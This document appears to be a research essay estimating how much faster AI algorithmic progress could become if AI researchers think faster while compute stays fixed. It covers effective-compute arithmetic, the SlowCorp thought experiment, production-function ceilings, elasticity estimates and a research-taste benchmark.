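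Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) suggests that researchers may have been picking the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, and that they would run short of them if hardware stopped growing. To estimate the effect, it compares two studies of image recognition. One found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. The other, by Hernandez and Brown, held performance fixed at AlexNet's level and found a doubling every 16 months. Forethought therefore multiplies its estimate of the returns to research by 9/16. The correction is rough because the two studies also differ in other ways, but the concern behind it is reasonable.

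*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and assumes that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. Its model rules out runaway progress from software alone, so if the model is right, faster thinking gives at most a one-off gain. But the model can't serve as evidence that compute spending drives algorithmic progress, because it assumes this from the start.

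### Adding compute and algorithms together

At the other extreme, algorithmic progress might speed up tenfold and stay that way. Overall progress would still speed up by less than tenfold, because part of it comes from using more compute.

Epoch AI explains that researchers often measure compute and algorithmic progress together as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and Ho's 2024 study of language models implies that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. If both estimates are right, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year (4.1 × 3 = 12.3).

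We have to compare these factors by their logarithms, because capabilities tend to rise by about the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor. The natural logarithm of 4.1 is 1.41 and that of 3 is 1.10, which makes 2.51 a year in total. If algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster, its part rises to 10.99 and the total to 12.40. Overall progress is then 12.40 / 2.51 ≈ 4.9 times faster. In general,

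overall speedup = 1 + a(m − 1)

where a is the share of progress that comes from algorithms (44% here) and m is how many times faster algorithmic progress becomes.

The newer study by Ho and colleagues gives a higher rate. They assume that a model's capability rises linearly with the natural logarithm of its training compute, and measure the slope within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained by a single recipe. The slope averages 0.168 units. Better methods raise frontier capability by 0.297 units a year at constant compute, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. At that rate, algorithms account for 56% of overall progress, and making them improve ten times faster speeds up overall progress by a factor of 6.0.

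The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimates run from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which generation of Llama sets the slope. Other estimates also vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year by tracking the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score. However, the overall speedup varies much less than these estimates.

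| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress from algorithms | Overall speedup if algorithms improve ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 | 33% | 4.0 |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3 | 44% | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 56% | 6.0 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 62% | 6.6 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 74% | 7.7 |

Changing the assumed growth rate of compute also makes little difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the most compute-intensive models use about five times more compute each year. With that figure and threefold algorithmic progress, the speedup is 4.7 instead of 4.9. Kaplan, of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, which supports the lower rows of the table.

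The tenfold increase itself is the most important assumption, because researchers who think ten times faster may not improve algorithms ten times faster. If they spend 60% of their time thinking, algorithmic progress speeds up only 2.2-fold. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.5 if annual efficiency gains are threefold, or 1.7 if they are sixfold. If hardware sets the pace after an initial catch-up, there is no lasting speedup.

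The calculation also treats the growth of compute and the progress of algorithms as separate, although the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. By the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, when the transformer's compute grows 4.1-fold in a year, the LSTM's must grow 4.1^(0.093/0.067), or about 7.1-fold, to match its performance. Efficiency relative to the LSTM therefore rises 1.7-fold a year without any new ideas. On a log scale, that is half of the threefold annual gain. If thinking ten times faster speeds up only the other half, overall progress becomes 3.0 times faster, not 4.9. This depends on extending curves from small experiments to much larger models, but it shows how counting the benefits of scale as new ideas could inflate the estimated speedup.

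A tenfold rate of algorithmic progress would also be hard to sustain. Efficiency would improve 3¹⁰-fold a year, or about 59,000-fold, and would double every 23 days. A developer who waited three months instead of starting a three-month training run could then do an equally good run in six days. Forethought expects developers to respond by shortening their training runs, and finds that this hardly changes its forecasts. But it guesses that efficiency can improve by only 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI systems take over AI research. At 59,000-fold a year, efficiency would improve by even 16 orders of magnitude in less than three and a half years.

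### The calculation in reverse

Given a known speedup in overall progress, the same formula can show how much faster algorithms must be improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an example. According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, the assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. It attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

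To double the rate of overall progress while compute grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress has to become 1 + 1/a times faster, where a is the share of overall progress that normally comes from algorithms. That is 3.3 times faster if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and 2.8 times faster if it grows sixfold. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers would have to speed up by more than this because they also need compute for experiments, and Cotra guesses a factor of 4 to 9.

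Cotra also argues that such a speedup might fade even with plenty of hardware, because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement then takes more work. AI would have to help them more and more over time to keep progress at twice the old rate. Cotra therefore thinks that keeping up that rate may by now require speeding researchers up about tenfold.

### When past gaps can inform forecasts

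A one-off catch-up could still matter a lot. Suppose ideas today trail the hardware by five years, as they did for the transformer if H was 2012. Clearing that backlog would bring five years of algorithmic progress at once. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that is a 243-fold gain, equal to a little over two years of ordinary overall progress. If it grows sixfold each year, the catch-up would equal nearly three years.

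We can't assume that today's backlog is the same size. For a past gap to tell us much about the future, researchers would need about as much compute for each hour of thinking as they had then. If researchers think ten times faster and the number of chips stays the same, they will have a tenth of the compute for each hour of thought and will wait for experiments more often. Companies can respond by buying more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI assistance gives a company a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. Accounting for this lowers the share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI from METR's 80% to less than half. Compute per hour of thinking might then stay roughly constant, but some of the speedup would come from the extra chips.

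The ideas would also have to be of a similar kind. Faster thinking would have shortened the work on the transformer much more than the work on multi-token prediction, whose experiments took more compute than training GPT-3. The transformer's five years are a poor guide if more of the remaining ideas are like multi-token prediction, though the gaps could be larger if more of them are changes to training data or software that need little compute.

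Finally, the advances we study would have to be a fair sample. People discuss the transformer partly because it seems to have come late. If one advance in ten came five years late and the other nine came as soon as the hardware allowed, the average gap would be six months. A forecaster who looked only at the late one would overestimate the average gap tenfold.

Measurements of algorithmic progress have a similar problem. Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and several kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. If those percentages compare logarithms, algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the progress, and improving them ten times faster would make overall progress 4 to 5.5 times faster. But Grace advised treating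 the figures as optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

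## What each side concludes about faster-thinking researchers

The two sides disagree about how much faster algorithms would improve if researchers had far more time to think but no more compute. People who expect a large effect guess that fully automated research would go 10 or 20 times faster. People who expect a small effect think a shortage of compute would limit progress to a few times today's rate, however many researchers a company had and however fast they thought.

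### Three companies with the same compute

Greenblatt and Lifland argue for a large effect in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) by comparing three imaginary companies. Each can use a total of 10 million Nvidia H100 chip-years, but they differ enormously in how much thinking they can do.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
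| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median employee of a leading AI company | Mixed, like a leading company that has hired quickly | All like the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company in which AI systems have completely taken over research. It has 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times faster than a person, so each gets 50 years of working time in one calendar year. The company has 10 million chips, but per year of the researchers' working time, those chips do only as much computation as 200,000 chips do in a calendar year.

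Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, so he expects automation to speed up algorithmic progress at least 10 times, and his best guess is about 20 times. If someone thinks SlowCorp would make much less progress than NormalCorp but that automation would make little difference, he challenges them to explain why the two steps should differ so much.

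His main argument that they shouldn't is that nothing makes human speed special. He imagines aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. To these aliens, an automated company would look much like NormalCorp. Greenblatt says that if we can't tell whether we are in the aliens' position or our own, we should make the same guess about both steps.

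Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the steps might differ. They made the increase in staff 50-fold but the decrease only fivefold because large teams waste more effort than small ones. People also take time to get started, so a week is an unusually bad length for a research project. And lacking the few best researchers, as SlowCorp does, may hurt a company more than having thousands of them would help it.

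The most serious reason is that today's companies may have roughly balanced their spending on staff and compute, in which case reducing the amount of thinking their researchers do could hurt them far more than increasing it would help. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water will hardly grow more. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. He points out that the compute available for research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012 and the field kept making progress throughout, so progress can't depend on keeping staff and compute within a narrow range of balance.

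One commenter also objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, which nobody would know how to use. The field adapted gradually to its seven orders of magnitude, so a company that had always had SlowCorp's mix of inputs would have developed different methods, such as more automatic searches over settings. Another commenter suspected that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one.

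The first of these objections also supports Greenblatt's argument, because AutomatedCorp could adapt too, and its researchers would have 50 years of working time to do it. But the objection still makes SlowCorp's imagined failure poor evidence, since SlowCorp fails largely because the change is so sudden.

### A ceiling on what thinking can add

Economists have a standard formula for the balance between two inputs, called the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

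Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K the compute for experiments, L the amount of research labour and α the weight on compute. The exponent ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, which economists quote more often, is 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose that ρ is −0.2, α is one half, and both inputs start at 1. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, so the second term disappears and leaves

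Y = (½)^(−5) = 32

Infinitely many researchers would therefore make progress only 32 times faster. The table shows the speedup for other values of ρ and for finite amounts of extra labour.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
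| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If researchers think ten times faster, the speedup is between about 2 and 3 in every row of the table, so the choice of ρ matters little. The last section's formula for thinking and waiting time is the case ρ = −1, where 1 − α is the share of time spent thinking. The two sides disagree much more about a thousandfold increase in labour, which is closer to what full automation might bring.

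The formula also shows a weakness in the three-company argument. Each step changes effective labour about 160-fold, after Greenblatt and Lifland's allowance for the inefficiency of large teams. The results below for the two steps ignore staff quality and again take α as one half.

| ρ | NormalCorp's lead over SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp's lead over NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13-fold | 13-fold |
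| −0.2 | 23-fold | 7-fold |
| −0.4 | 38-fold | 4-fold |

Being sure that SlowCorp would be crippled therefore doesn't show whether automation would help a lot. A stronger bottleneck makes SlowCorp do worse and AutomatedCorp gain less. Greenblatt could reply that we don't know where we are on the curve, which is what the alien example was meant to show. But both we and the aliens could find out by checking whether a little more thinking or a little more compute helps progress more.

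Greenblatt has since used his own formula, which Tadepalli describes as labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. This is the case ρ = 0, with slightly more weight on labour. With compute fixed, a 160-fold increase in labour speeds up progress 16-fold, which is close to Greenblatt's original guess. The formula puts no limit on the speed-up from extra labour, so it can't be used to show that no limit exists.

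Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that there is a low limit on how much AI research could speed up without more compute. They relied on a 2014 study of American factories by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4. If ρ were the same for AI research, the limit would be about six times the current speed. Other estimates for the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and about 100 times.

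### Why Davidson doubts the ceiling

Tom Davidson examines this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. Davidson accepts that compute bottlenecks are one of the best objections to the idea, but thinks figures from factories are a weak guide to AI research.

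Part of his complaint is that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies typically varies by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company staffed entirely by equals of its best employee would make progress six times faster than one staffed entirely by median employees. That speedup alone would exceed a ceiling of 5.7, although it is measured against an all-median company, which would be slower than today's companies.

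Economists also tend to find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods. Davidson reports the economist Chad Jones's explanation that people eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. A factory might take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. In the extreme, they could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and run no experiments. He offers this extremely inefficient method only as a toy example, but it shows that no finite ceiling can be exactly right.

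Davidson puts more weight on the point that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers double the efficiency of training, they can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. In the formula, K then rises along with L, and the ceiling rises in proportion to K. The argument is strong as long as experiments that use little compute remain informative. But if a company needs to test ideas near the size of its largest models, and uses the saved compute to make those models even larger, better algorithms don't let it run more tests.

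He also thinks researchers could make progress in several ways, including small experiments, better data and better software around existing models, and would use whichever needed the least compute. A bottleneck in one would then slow progress only if the others had bottlenecks too.

Finally, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could optimise every part of the software, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. He derives his range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, from this judgement about the maximum speed, so the range can't provide separate support for the judgement. Forethought describes the piece as a rough research note, and Davidson gives a software intelligence explosion only a 10 to 40% chance of happening despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as an increase in effective training compute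 of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year, without new hardware.

Davidson adds that any ρ in his range gives similar results until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. This is true for tenfold growth, but at thousandfold growth the values in his range already give speedups from 10 to 32 times.

Davidson's later paper, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), considers a different objection, that scale-dependent methods make past progress look greater than it would have been on fixed hardware. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company tests the new methods with 10²⁵ FLOP, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. On a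 log scale, about a quarter of the measured progress came from the larger training run.

This error is small if companies measure their progress against the previous year's methods, as Davidson guesses they do. It is much larger in studies that compare today's transformers with the LSTM, because training runs have grown for a decade and widened the gap between the two. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which would show how large the correction should be.

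### What companies bought

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy a lot more compute for each researcher, while a company that can't will keep the ratio about the same. They estimated the elasticity from how strongly this ratio responded to changes in relative prices.

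They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in two ways. The first used total research compute as the compute input and gave an elasticity of about 2.6, or a ρ of about 0.6. This means that labour can easily replace compute, with no ceiling on the progress that extra labour can bring. The second used the number of experiments a company could run close to the size of the leading models, each of which took more compute as those models grew. That elasticity was about −0.1, effectively zero, so extra thinking would add nothing without more large experiments.

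The two results are very far apart, and we can't tell from the data which to believe. Four companies over eleven years would give 44 data points, but there are fewer because Anthropic and DeepSeek are less than eleven years old. Companies also bought chips for reasons unrelated to the price of researchers, such as the success of ChatGPT.

Anson Ho and Whitfill later called for experiments to replace this kind of inference. A company could, for example, give randomly chosen teams a tenth of their usual compute for a few months and compare their progress with that of other teams. It could also test the three-company argument on a small scale by letting some teams work only one day a week while their chips ran all seven. Either experiment would be expensive, and the second would show the effect of less thinking, although the question is about more thinking. But a company could repeat the second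 experiment with two or three different amounts of working time to see whether the benefit of extra time was already shrinking.

### Two readings of the years since AlexNet

Greenblatt's argument relies on research compute having grown ten-million-fold without progress stalling. But the field also gained many thousands of researchers, so history doesn't show what happens when one input grows alone. Algorithmic progress also sped up far less than Greenblatt's formula implies. With an exponent of 0.45, ten million times the compute should by itself make progress about 1,400 times faster. The measured rate has only risen from a doubling of efficiency every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition to a doubling roughly every five months in a recent estimate for frontier models.

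One explanation is that new ideas became harder to find almost as fast as compute grew. Another is that there were too few researchers to make full use of the extra compute. With ρ at −0.4 and labour fixed, more compute could have sped up progress by a factor of at most 5.7, which fits the record fairly well. If the second explanation is right, progress was limited for much of this period by how much thinking researchers could do, and faster researchers would have helped a great deal. They might not help as much now, when each researcher has far more compute.

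Commenters who disagreed with Greenblatt argued that progress depends on experiments near the frontier, and that the number of these did not grow by seven orders of magnitude over the same years, because frontier experiments used more compute as hardware improved. One asked whether endless experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced RLHF, tool use or reasoning models, since models that small may be too weak to learn such things at all. Another quoted Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who told Dwarkesh Patel that "things which can help at smaller scales can actually hurt at larger scales". Douglas said researchers have long lists of ideas, and that the hard part is choosing among them with very imperfect information.

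The history of RLHF only partly supports this. OpenAI developed the method on GPT-2 with mixed results, so a weak model was enough to discover it, but not to show how useful it would become. The transformer fits the near-frontier account less well, because all the published experiments behind it took about a thirtieth of the compute of the largest translation systems of the time. The Chinchilla study fits much better, since it took a third as much compute as GPT-3.

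Davidson replies more generally that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

This is a good point about the world as a whole, but the experiments that matter may be those run by the leading companies, which have taken a growing share of the chips. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs, enough for about 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as those runs combined. The number of experiments can therefore fall worldwide without falling at the companies that make most of the discoveries.

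If frontier experiments were the limit, companies could also respond by making their largest training runs smaller. Greenblatt suggested in the discussion that an automated company might aim for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, small enough to repeat many times. He estimated that this would give up about three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. A company whose algorithms improved ten times faster would make up that loss in about five months.

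### How far judgement can stretch an experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much a better choice of experiments saves, which both sides had previously guessed at. It gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, in areas such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran all the code. Everyone had 40 hours on a single H100.

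The comparison is based on compute. If the best human attempt at a problem reaches some score in 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two trying each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 against the best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

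In the production function, a multiplier of 2.3 is like having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. With ρ at −0.2, it would raise the ceiling from 32 to about 74. This is the best evidence so far for Davidson's claim that the ceiling moves, because it concerns how much researchers learn from each hour on a fixed stock of chips, the scarce input.

Other results give less support for a large speedup. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published components, and none contained an essential part that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything in 40 hours either, so this is little evidence of how the two compare. But the transformer was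 an invention in this sense, and TasteVal doesn't show whether models will make the next one with less compute.

The tasks are also easier than real research because each comes with a quick, reliable score. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That comparison is unfair to the model because the human baseline still had the score, and with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. All the experiments also fit on one chip, so the benchmark doesn't test whether small experiments are informative about large models.

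One part of the study comes close to testing how much extra thinking helps on fixed hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency was 1.38 times that of the same model at its highest ordinary setting, for 53% more total cost. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there could be no gain or a large one. Across all the settings they tried, though, more thinking went with a higher efficiency multiplier.

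Thinking can fully replace an experiment only if the researcher can predict the result. The best models, when asked to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the score would be the same as last time) and the limit set by random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. But these predictions concern small changes within a familiar task, and a researcher deciding in 2014 whether to drop recurrence had no such series of earlier scores to go by.

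Jaffe and Sherburn also put their TasteVal trend into a model by Cunningham and colleagues (2026) of when AI could keep speeding up its own development. In that model, progress sustains itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises effective research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the real figure at 9%, but left out improvements in judgement. On the TasteVal trend, each point makes experimental compute go about 15% further. That would be enough under most of the assumptions considered if AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only under the more favorable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

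### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Both sides can quote Anthropic's December 2026 statement, in which Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He credits algorithms because Claude models improved without much larger final training runs, but Anthropic still needed a great deal of compute to find those algorithms.

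Neither claim gives a value for ρ. Even if one input is the most important, more of the other can still help a lot. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says his colleague Sam McCandlish predicted that progress may keep speeding up as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish was arguing that regulators should look beyond the size of a single run, and he didn't estimate how much faster progress might become.

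Measurements from the companies also differ on how much research has already sped up. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that the loss of OpenAI's pre-trained models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Someone going by that estimate could conclude that research has sped up about as much as Greenblatt expects from full automation. But tests of what the finished models can do show no comparable acceleration, and researchers don't agree on why. Loss alone is a poor measure of a finished model, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.
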